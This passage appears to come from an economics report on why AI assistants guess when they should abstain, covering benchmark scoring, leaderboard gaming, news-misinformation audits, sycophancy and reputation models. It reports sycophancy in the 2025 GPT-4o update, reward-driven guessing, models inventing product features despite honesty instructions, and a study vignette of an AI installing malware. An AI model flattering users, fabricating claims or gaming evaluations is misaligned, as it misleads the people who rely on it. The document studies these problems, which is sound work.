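Most people who consult Artificial Analysis probably look first at its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A provider usually doesn't gain by guessing, even though accuracy has twice the weight.

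Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 35 because it is unsure. If it guessed on those 35 and got a fifth of them right, it would have 67 right and 33 wrong. The table compares abstaining and guessing under the actual weights and under a rule that gives all 15 points to accuracy.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Index points, accuracy only | Index points, actual weights |
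|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 5 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Guess every time | 67 | 33 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

Guessing raises the score by about 1 point under the accuracy rule but lowers it by 3.7 points under the actual rule. That loss is larger than the 3-point gap between the index's top two models in September 2026.

However, the formula can also lower a model's score for answering correctly. A model with 67 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 9 abstentions would score slightly lower if it turned an abstention into a right answer, because the rise in its hallucination rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The index also gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models must state their confidence on that test, but they are marked only on whether they are right, so guessing can still raise their scores.

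### Rankings by popular vote

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and later became LMArena, visitors vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests.

Votes reward guessing when voters miss errors. Suppose one model answers "I don't know" and the other gives a guess that has a 40% chance of being right. If voters choose the guess unless they spot an error, and they spot a quarter of errors, the guess will win 85% of the time. The model that answered "I don't know" wins more than half of these votes only if voters spot more than five in six errors.

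Length and formatting also affect votes, as they did in the Search Arena study by Miroyan and colleagues. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of Chatbot Arena, recalculated the site's ratings to control for length, headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Such adjustments don't measure whether an answer is true, so a short, confident error can still beat a short admission of ignorance.

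Providers can also choose what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Private testing inflates scores even if every version is equally good. If a company tests ten identical versions and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the top-rated version will look about 15 points better than it is. New votes after release will gradually correct this error, but they will not remove a real advantage that comes from voters liking a version's style. A company that chooses the version with the highest rating is selecting for that style advantage.

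Users may also get a different model from the one that won the votes. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to please voters. The public version entered the ranking at around 32nd.

### One right answer or five in a row

Most benchmarks measure a model's average success on a single try, which doesn't show whether it would give the same answer again. A model that always gets the same 90 questions in 100 right has the same average as one with a 90% chance on every question. If each model answered every question five times, the first would be right all five times on 90 questions and the second on only about 59. Users can learn which questions the first model gets wrong, but they can't do this with the second because its errors fall randomly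 across all the questions.

Artificial Analysis measures consistency in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents. Each model answers every question five times, and the headline score counts only the questions it gets right all five times. Artificial Analysis argues that an AI tool for this work is useful only if people can rely on its answers without checking them. It also reports the average score on a single try and the share of questions a model gets right at least once, so readers can compare a model's reliability with its best performance.

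The exam probably makes models look worse than everyday use would, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Most of the errors (73%) came from misreading images rather than from gaps in knowledge. If a model fails a question only sometimes, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used might still catch some of these errors, since the model's answers would disagree.

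### Who has adopted penalty-based scores

Evaluators have made the biggest changes. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, when it added AA-Omniscience to its index in version 4.0. MMLU-Pro was one of the nine tests that Kalai and colleagues had found gave no credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), AA-Omniscience counted for 12% of the index in June 2026. It now counts for 15%.

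Developers have been quicker to adopt scores that penalise errors than to build models that decline to answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues credit Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with a net score that deducts one mark per error. Yet a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answered more often when unsure than Opus 4.8 had, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its overall score on AA-Omniscience still rose by 7 points. When each error deducts one mark, a new version's net score rises whenever it gains more right answers than wrong ones, so a provider can improve its score while its model makes more errors.

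The clearest demand from buyers comes from lawyers. In studies by Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, legal experts named hallucinations as a main reason for preferring one thorough response over another. Artificial Analysis then worked with Harvey to revise a benchmark of 120 legal tasks so that a model scores zero on any task where its work contains a serious hallucination. The check compares the work only with the documents supplied for the task, so it would not catch an invented court case, the error that has embarrassed lawyers most often.

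There is little evidence that ordinary users choose assistants by scores that penalise wrong answers. General rankings are easier to find and understand, and most people encounter penalised scores only as a small part of such rankings. These scores also apply the same penalty for all users, although a wrong answer about a lease does far more harm than one in a quiz.

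## What assistants have done as competition has grown

If competition pushes providers to answer when they should abstain, assistants should decline fewer questions and make confident errors more often as it grows. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in 2026, which shows that competition has grown. But two other changes in the same years could have had similar effects. Providers gave their assistants web search and relaxed the training that had made most chatbots decline questions about news and politics in 2024, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

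| Possible cause | Where abstentions should fall | Where errors should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for users | On all uncertain questions, with or without web search | Where users seldom notice errors |
| Web search | On recent events | Where reliable web pages are scarce |
| Less caution about politics | On news and politics | On news and politics |

The best test would be to ask the same assistants the same questions every year, with web search on and off. The main public series instead uses new questions each time and tests chatbots as they are offered to the public.

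### Fewer refusals and a noisier record on errors

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and catalogues false claims, has audited leading chatbots since July 2024. In each audit, it tests every chatbot on 10 false claims that are spreading online, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, another assumes it is true, and the third is written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats a false claim with a warning to be cautious still counts as misinformation.

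NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that non-responses fell from 31% to 0% between August 2024 and August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. The table also includes the first audit (NewsGuard, 2024) and the June and July 2025 audits (NewsGuard, 2025; NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks |
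|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, published July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a false-claim rate of just over 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary gave no overall rate.

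The fall in non-responses is large and fairly steady, but the change in false claims depends on which months one compares. False claims nearly doubled from August to August, but fell by a third from the first audit to July 2025. They then jumped 15 points in a single month, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the year. Each audit has about 300 responses but only 10 claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds 10 points to the result.

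Taken at face value, the August figures suggest that answering more did users little good. Non-responses fell by 31 points, while debunks rose by 14 and false claims by 17. If nothing else changed, about 45% of the new answers were right, so they help users only if the loss from an error, L, is below about 0.8. The value of 100 responses fell from 33 to 30 with L at 1, and from −3 to −40 with L at 3.

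NewsGuard (2025) reported that its own "fail rate" fell from 49% to 35% over the same year, which gives the opposite impression. That rate counts a non-response as a failure, as most benchmarks do.

NewsGuard's prompts also overstate the danger to ordinary users. A chatbot shouldn't write propaganda on request, but when it does, it doesn't mislead the person who asked for it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reasonably defends these prompts as a test of real misuse, but misuse is a different problem from users being unable to observe reliability. The claims are also unusually hard for chatbots to assess, because NewsGuard tests them in the month they spread, when few fact checks exist.

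NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results because alarming audits help sell its services. It licenses its data to AI companies and offers to test their products, advertising that its testing cuts failures by two thirds or more. The firm also tells developers that declining to answer sidesteps the problem, so a provider that followed its advice would decline less often.

### What web search explains

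NewsGuard links the change to web search. Without search, a chatbot has no information about events after its training, so its only honest response to a question about last week's news is often to say so. With search, it finds pages on the subject and may repeat their claims, even when the pages were written to deceive it.

The quality of those pages greatly affects how often chatbots repeat false claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on 10 pro-China false claims in English and Mandarin. On the non-malicious prompts, the chatbots repeated 15% of claims about the West when asked in English and 38% of claims about Taiwan when asked in Mandarin. This 23-point gap is larger than the rise NewsGuard found over a year, even though the companies and their rivals were the same in both cases. Lin and Blachez attribute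 it to the scarcity of reliable sources on Taiwan and the amount of state-sponsored content in Mandarin.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an independent audit of six chatbots, which were asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best three answered more than 93% correctly. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in another 33% it relied on a page about something similar. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, based on an English-language industry website, although the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%.

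But poor search results don't explain why a chatbot answers anyway. A careful assistant can say that it couldn't find the right article, but the Stanford researchers found that chatbots gave little or no indication when they had used a substitute article. The researchers also put false details into some questions. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false detail 80% of the time but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the multiple-choice format, which pushes a model to pick an option, but the gap suggests that models often flag a problem and still answer wrongly.

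Benchmarks run without web search should separate the two explanations better, but their results are mixed. Claude Opus 5 abstained less than its predecessor, while o4-mini's successor abstained far more.

Competition may also push providers to add web search, since a provider whose rivals can discuss today's news has to offer the same or lose users. In that case competition would have produced more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and better sources might help more than a higher threshold for answering.

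Answers to ordinary news questions seem to have improved in the same period. A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of assistants' answers to questions about its news. The figure was 37% in a later study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EBU and the BBC also reported improvement, but warned against comparing the later study's full results, from 22 broadcasters, with the earlier study. Chatbots could have become better at answering everyday news questions while becoming worse at handling deliberate falsehoods.

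### Different records in the same market

Only some providers got worse under the same competition. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Gemini's rate of false claims rose from 7% to 17% while Claude's did not change, Axios reported. Euronews (2025) put Claude's rate at 10% and Mistral's at a steady 37%, while Perplexity's rose from 0% to 46%. No chatbot declined a prompt in August 2025, so Claude and Mistral evidently began answering every prompt without repeating more falsehoods.

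These rankings are fragile. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Gemini's change amounts to three more bad responses. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an earlier test of 200 queries in which Perplexity, one of the worst chatbots in August 2025, had the lowest error rate. ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer every query in that test, and 57% of its answers were completely wrong.

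Competition also hasn't stopped companies from selling assistants that sometimes abstain. In February 2026, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl asked three voice assistants to produce audio of false claims (*Risky AI*, 2026). ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The test was about misuse, so it does not show that Alexa+ would admit it didn't know the answer to a question about a lease.

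### Chatbots compared with search engines

The most favourable result for chatbots comes from a test that NewsGuard helped to run. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. In July 2026 the researchers put the questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States and four search engines. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

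Chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed less often than search results, even though the test was generous to search engines. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if users would never click on it.

This comparison affects when a chatbot should abstain, because a user who gets an "I don't know" may turn to a search engine. Suppose L is 3 and a chatbot has a 72% chance of being right, which is below the efficient threshold of 75%. The chatbot should still answer if the user would otherwise believe a search result with a 65% chance of being right. The threshold should be higher when users have a better source to turn to, such as a lawyer.

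The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links beneath them. Google's appeared for all but three of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk it. After NPR showed Microsoft the failures, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context. The test also covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether chatbots had improved. Still, it weakens NewsGuard's 35% figure as evidence that people would be better off without chatbots.

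### Whether assistants have become more agreeable

Pressure to please users should also make assistants more sycophantic over time. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for this trend in 54 models from eight companies. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a user described a decision and leaned toward one option, such as giving away a substantial part of $3. Another model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against that option.

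Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could easily be chance. At that rate, models would take about 10 years to become as sycophantic as a version the researchers designed to be sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,510 Americans made a series of decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. The baseline chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised that share to 77%. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again.

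| Change in | More sycophantic version instead of baseline | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

People slightly disliked the extra sycophancy, although the evidence on whether they wanted the same chatbot again is weak. The baseline chatbot made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution and drew them away from their initial leanings, which 82% of the experts surveyed had not expected. The more sycophantic version reduced errors less and made people surer of their choices.

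The lack of a trend counts against the idea that competition makes assistants ever more flattering. It doesn't show that competition is harmless, because Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched the level of sycophancy users prefer, which would also produce no trend. The experiment didn't include a less sycophantic version, so it can't show whether people would have liked one better. Naveed and Fain's participants did prefer an ordinary model to a more objective one.

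### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that excessively flattered users and endorsed their ideas. Users mocked it publicly, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signs from users.

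The episode supports both sides. Ratings from short trials led the company to pick a worse model, and public exposure then made it quickly reverse the decision. But users can't spot a wrong answer about a lease the way they can spot flattery, so the same correction may not work for hallucinations.

A lasting effect on usage is also hard to find. OpenAI reported roughly 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025 and 900 million by February 2026. Some users could have left despite that growth, but complaints seem to have mattered more than lost customers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for subscribers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who didn't know which model they were using preferred the newer one on average. Loyal users of a model can evidently want something different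 from the average person in a blind test.

### Whether usage follows accuracy

The best public data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies and change models with little effort. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that apps commonly use several models at once. Competition should favour careful assistants when users can compare answers, as these developers can.

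*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand responds little to price and that many users will pay more for quality or stability. Some models that cost almost nothing attract little use because developers don't find them dependable enough. Dependability here can include staying online and responding quickly, as well as getting answers right.

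Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study that found they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies had 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still rising. Developers may have paid more for reliability and switched when open models caught up, or they may have been slow to switch to the cheaper models. The traffic figures cannot show which explanation is right because they are not matched to error rates.

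Consumer data are even less informative. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates of false claims in August 2025, and ChatGPT's market share fell over the following months, which would be consistent with users moving to more accurate assistants. But by July 2026 ChatGPT had the lowest rate of the 11 chatbots that Lin and Blachez tested, at 13%. According to Stanford HAI, about half of the US adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they thought was inaccurate, but they kept using chatbots.

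### What these data can establish about cause

The strongest causal evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, because they assigned the chatbots at random. Making an assistant more sycophantic than today's typical model slightly lowered people's opinion of it. The contrast between English and Mandarin also makes it likely that poor sources cause false answers, although the languages differ in other ways too.

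No similar comparison is available for competition, because all of the chatbots that NewsGuard audited faced more rivals at about the same time as they gained web search. The audits therefore show that chatbots stopped declining questions about false news stories, but not that competition was the reason. Comparing countries with more and fewer rivals would not help much, because providers usually sell the same model everywhere.

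A provider could settle much of the question by raising the answering threshold for a random group of users. Its own records would show how many leave after an "I don't know" and how many leave after an answer that turns out to be wrong. From these figures it could directly estimate the penalty for abstaining, s, and how often users act on the errors they detect. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that the company already runs trials of this general kind before a release.

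## Whether reputation keeps providers careful

If users leave after a wrong answer, a provider has a reason to check its answers even though users can't see the checking. But this holds only if the provider loses money when a user leaves. A provider that sells at cost makes no profit from its users, so it loses no money if it skips the checks and they leave.

### A price worth protecting

Klein and Leffler concluded in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that buyers have to pay more than cost to get quality they can't inspect in advance. The premium gives the seller future profit, and the seller keeps its promises as long as that profit is worth more than the one-time gain from breaking them. A seller who charges less has too little to lose by breaking its promises, so buyers should distrust it.

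Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, showed that the premium equals the saving from cheating multiplied by r, the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the cheating. In the earlier example, a reliable assistant costs the provider $20 a month per user and an unreliable one $5, so a provider that cheats saves $15. The table assumes an interest rate of 1% a month. Its last row adds ordinary customer turnover to Shapiro's formula.

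| When users find out | Premium per month |
|---|---|
| After one month | $0.15 |
| After one year | $1.90 |
| With a 10% chance each month | $1.50 |
| With a 10% chance each month, while 10% of users leave each month anyway | $18.33 |

A small premium is enough for reputation to keep providers careful in the first three rows, but the last row requires a larger premium than users would pay. An unreliable assistant sold at its cost of $5 leaves a user $5 better off, so nobody would pay more than $25 for the reliable one, which limits the premium to $5. A minimum quality standard would reduce the premium needed, because it limits how much a provider can save by cheating.

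These profits attract new companies. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers then compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, and that this spending acts as collateral. Training a model is a similar expense, since a company can't recover the cost if its users leave. An AI company that loses money overall can therefore still have a strong reason to keep its users, as long as each one brings in more than they cost to serve.

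Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that competition can destroy the premium. Suppose every provider of a reliable assistant charges $21, and one cuts its price to $20.50 for a month. Users have no reason to expect worse service from it, because cheating would save $15 at either price and honesty still protects future sales at $21. If the users it attracts stay, the discount is profitable. But every rival can do the same, and if no provider can ever charge $21, none has future profit to protect. The argument fails if new users soon leave, because the company would then do better to cheat them while it had them, and they would expect this. Kranton suggests that guilds and professional associations may have helped guarantee quality by restraining such competition.

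Rivals can also strengthen the threat of losing users. A monopolist with a long good record has little to fear from one bad answer, because its users will blame the mistake on bad luck. If a rival has an equally good record, one noticed error may make a user switch.

### A model of hidden checking

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies this idea to AI services. In its model, competing companies buy answers from a general-purpose model, check them and resell them. Users see the price and which model the company uses, but not how much effort, e, it puts into checking. The chance of an error is h = h₀·exp(−βe), where h₀ is the error rate without checking and β measures how well checking works. A user who gets a wrong answer notices it and leaves for good, and a new user who doesn't know about the error arrives.

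Checking an answer costs c(e). A company that skips it saves that amount but raises its chance of losing the user from h to h₀. It therefore checks only if

c(e) ≤ δ(h₀ − h)V

where V is the profit it expects from keeping the user, and the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit from the next answer. Competition pushes the price down until the two sides are equal. With k as the fee for the underlying model, this gives

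price = k + c(e)(1 + R), where R = (1 − δ(1 − h)) / (δ(h₀ − h)).

The premium is c(e) × R. In a one-off deal, future profit has no weight, so δ is zero and only zero effort satisfies the condition. Companies can then compete only on price and the model they use, because users can see both.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, β is 0.70, checking costs e²/8 and δ is 0.95. Low-stakes users gain 1 from a right answer and lose 1.5 from a wrong one, while high-stakes users gain 3 and lose 10. The companies can buy a model with a 20% error rate for 0.05 per answer, or one with a 13% error rate for 0.30.

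Iyidogan and Ozkes report that effort levels off at about 1.97, with an error rate below 2%. The reported error rate appears to be wrong. At that effort, exp(−βe) is 0.25, so checking removes three quarters of the errors and leaves an error rate of about 5% with the cheap model or 3% with the better one. Getting below 2% with the cheap model would take an effort of 3.3 and cost 1.35 per answer, more than a right answer is worth to a low-stakes user.

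With the cheap model, an effort of 1.97 costs 0.49 and requires a price of 0.87, of which 0.33 is profit. Keeping a user is worth 3.4 to the company. Skipping the check raises the chance of losing that user by 15 percentage points, and the expected loss just cancels the saving. The price is also very close to the most that low-stakes users will pay, which would explain why effort stops rising there.

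Below that ceiling, effort depends on the mix of users. Each company offers all users the same contract, and competition makes it the best contract for the average user. The table shows the solution for four mixes.

| High-stakes users | Model used | Effort | Error rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cheap | 0.88 | 11% | 0.31 |
| 25% | Cheap | 1.41 | 7.5% | 0.55 |
| 50% | Better | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.82 |
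| 100% | Better | 1.91 | 3.4% | 1.17 |

High-stakes users gain more from accuracy, so more checking becomes worthwhile as their share grows. Companies switch to the better model once that share passes 26%. Effort drops at that point, but the error rate keeps falling. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get AI services that are more carefully checked and more expensive.

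### When users miss errors

Users of legal and medical advice seldom notice every error, although in the model they notice all of them. As an extension not in Iyidogan and Ozkes's article, suppose users notice only a share d of errors and leave only after an error they notice. The condition for checking becomes c(e) ≤ δd(h₀ − h)V, and V rises because users stay longer.

The table uses the cheap model. Its second and fourth columns assume an effort of 1.97, where skipping a check always saves 0.49.

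| Errors noticed (d) | Expected loss from skipping a check, at a price of 0.87 | Error rate if the price stays at 0.87 | Price needed to keep the error rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 6% | 1.04 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10% | 2.40 |

Reputation weakens gradually as users miss more errors. Even if users detect only 10% of errors, a price of 0.87 is enough to halve the cheap model's error rate of 20%. But the price of full checking soon exceeds what the checking is worth to users. Low-stakes users would refuse to pay it in every row except the first. High-stakes users would pay up to 2.35, but at a detection rate of 10% the price is higher than that, so they would refuse too.

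All of these prices are probably too low, because the condition compares full checking only with no checking. A company that charges 0.87 could cut its effort from 1.97 to 0.94, which would save 0.37 per answer and raise the error rate to about 10%. Even if users notice every error, this would be more profitable than checking fully. To remove that temptation, the price would have to be about 2 if users notice every error and 2.7 if they notice half. Even high-stakes users would not pay 2.7. More high-stakes users would still lead to more checking under this stricter condition.

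### How quickly users learn

Reputation gives providers more reason to be careful when people use an assistant often, because a daily user can soon punish a decline in quality. One brand also covers many tasks, so a programmer who catches a mistake in code may stop asking the same assistant about medicines, where they would probably not have noticed a mistake. Reputation also works better for large firms. Klein and Leffler point out that a large firm's customers are more likely to have friends who bought from the same firm, so they hear about bad quality sooner.

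In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how beliefs about an assistant's accuracy carry over between tasks. They had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. When a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Mistakes in one task can therefore reduce trust in others, but good grammar checking can also lead users to trust a provider's travel advice more than they should.

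Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule justifies. In Shapiro's formula, the premium doubles when buyers learn half as fast.

Press reports on tests such as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) can reach users who never noticed an error themselves. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) surveyed 2,000 British adults, and 45% said they would be less likely to ask generative AI about the news after learning that its summaries may contain mistakes. Their behaviour may change less than they predict, since many Americans who have seen apparent errors in chatbots' news answers still use the chatbots.

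A good reputation may also make errors harder to detect, because people question a trusted source less. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built this effect into a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. The platform couldn't verify the listings and had only complaints to go on, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that applies only when the complaint rate exceeds about 7.5%, so that mistaken complaints don't hurt honest sellers. For the same complaint rate, the penalty lowers a top-rated seller's reputation 4.6 times as much as a bottom-rated seller's. That ratio depends on how much less buyers question trusted sellers, which Yang and colleagues assumed rather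 than measured.

The models invented far fewer features when doing so reduced their sales, but only if they were reminded to reconsider their behaviour each time their rating fell. Just stating the rule in their instructions did not have the same effect. A similar scheme for AI assistants would need someone other than the provider to collect complaints, and it would still miss errors that users never notice.

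For reputation to work, buyers also have to punish bad service when they find it. In Erlei and Meub's simulated markets, repeated dealings barely restrained selfish experts, because the AI customers did not punish dishonesty. Reputation may therefore be weaker when people let AI agents choose services for them.

### New models and free users

An assistant's reputation comes largely from models that its provider has since replaced. Fortune reported that Google released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days in 2026. At that pace, users who need a year to judge a model's reliability will still be judging it when its successors come out, and a provider can use one model's good reputation to sell a worse successor.

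Klein and Leffler show that reputation fails if everyone knows when a seller will stop trading. The seller has no reason to be honest in the last period, so buyers won't pay a premium then. With no future premium to lose, the seller has no reason to be honest in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. AI companies outlive their models, so this argument doesn't apply to them as long as users blame the company for a bad model. But if users judge each release separately, the company has less reason to maintain a model that it will soon replace.

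A company that expects more customers has more future profit to lose, so a smaller price premium can keep it honest. But many of those customers will be newcomers who know nothing of its past mistakes, which makes cheating more profitable.

Most users pay nothing, so providers earn no price premium from them. A provider's reason to keep a free user is the chance of earning money from them later, for example through a subscription. If a free user would never have brought in money, losing them saves the provider money.

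Business customers put the most pressure on providers to be careful, because they pay, often test what they buy and may stay for years. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, they also improve the service for everyone else, but only because all users get the same contract. If half of the users have high stakes and everyone shares a contract, the error rate is 5.1%. With separate contracts, it is 3.4% for high-stakes users and 11% for the rest. AI companies already sell different versions to different customers, so a tenant who asks a free assistant about a lease gets a service designed for people with less at stake.

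### Who gets the blame

A provider loses nothing from an error that a user notices but blames on something else, such as their own badly worded question. The d in the extended model is therefore the share of errors that cause the provider to lose a user. If users notice 40% of errors and hold the provider responsible for half of those, d is only 20%.

In a BBC and Ipsos survey, 20% of people put a high degree of blame for a mistake in an AI news summary on the AI technology, 18% on the company providing it and 13% on the news organisation named in the summary. Someone who blames the technology in general has no reason to expect a rival assistant to be better.

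People also tend to judge AI systems as a group. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government systems for tasks such as allocating benefits. People who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail too, and they generalised less from one person's failure to another person. Longoni and colleagues traced the difference to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are.

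Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a similar effect for misconduct. Participants read about a named human or AI assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. The AI's behaviour lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Neither study tested competing chatbots with well-known names, which people may find easier to tell apart.

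If a careless provider's errors drive people away from all assistants, that provider bears only part of the cost, roughly in proportion to its market share. Small providers therefore have the least reason to protect the industry's reputation.

Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, shows that a group's bad name can outlast the members who earned it, so newcomers suffer for what their predecessors did. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, show that a shared name can also help, because it gives buyers more information about past quality, which can make a good reputation worthwhile for producers too small to build one alone. But a shared name also tempts each member to cut quality and rely on the others. Small companies that advertise the same underlying model are in a similar position, because users may judge all of them by the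 model's name even though each company decides how carefully to check the answers.

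## Warranties, liability and insurance

A provider that relies only on its reputation loses the users who notice an error and leave. If it has also promised to pay for wrong answers, it loses money on each error that a user can prove. Such a warranty signals reliability before the purchase, because a less accurate assistant costs more to guarantee. After the purchase, it gives the provider an incentive to reduce errors, because fewer errors mean fewer payments. It also insures users by compensating them for some of their losses.

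Michael Spence analysed guarantees in 1977 for products whose failure rate buyers misjudge. In 1981 Sanford Grossman showed what buyers could learn from a warranty in the ideal case, where they can easily prove every failure and do nothing to cause it. In that case, the seller of the best product gains by guaranteeing it fully. Buyers treat the lack of a full guarantee as a bad sign, so the seller of the next-best product offers one too, and so on down to the worst.

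### A warranty only the reliable provider offers

Suppose one assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong and another gets 10% wrong. Both providers consider paying users $50 for each proven error, and users prove and claim for 20% of errors. For every 100 answers, the reliable assistant makes 2 errors on average, which lead to 0.4 claims and cost its provider $20. The unreliable assistant makes 10 errors, which lead to 2 claims and cost its provider $100.

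If offering the warranty brings in an extra $60 per 100 answers, the reliable provider gains $40 and the unreliable one would lose $40. Only the reliable provider profits if the extra revenue is between $20 and $100, so the warranty meets the condition for a believable signal, which a confident tone does not.

The same warranty is a weaker incentive to reduce errors. If each error costs a user $50, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% saves users $400 per 100 answers. It saves the provider only $80 in claims, because the warranty pays out on only a fifth of errors. A provider would therefore reject an improvement that cost $100. A payout of $250 would correct this, because the provider would then pay an average of $50 per error. But a successful claimant would receive five times their loss, which would encourage false claims. As insurance, the $50 warranty covers only a fifth of users' losses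 on average.

### When users can prove few errors

The signal disappears if errors are hard to prove. The table keeps the extra revenue at $60 per 100 answers.

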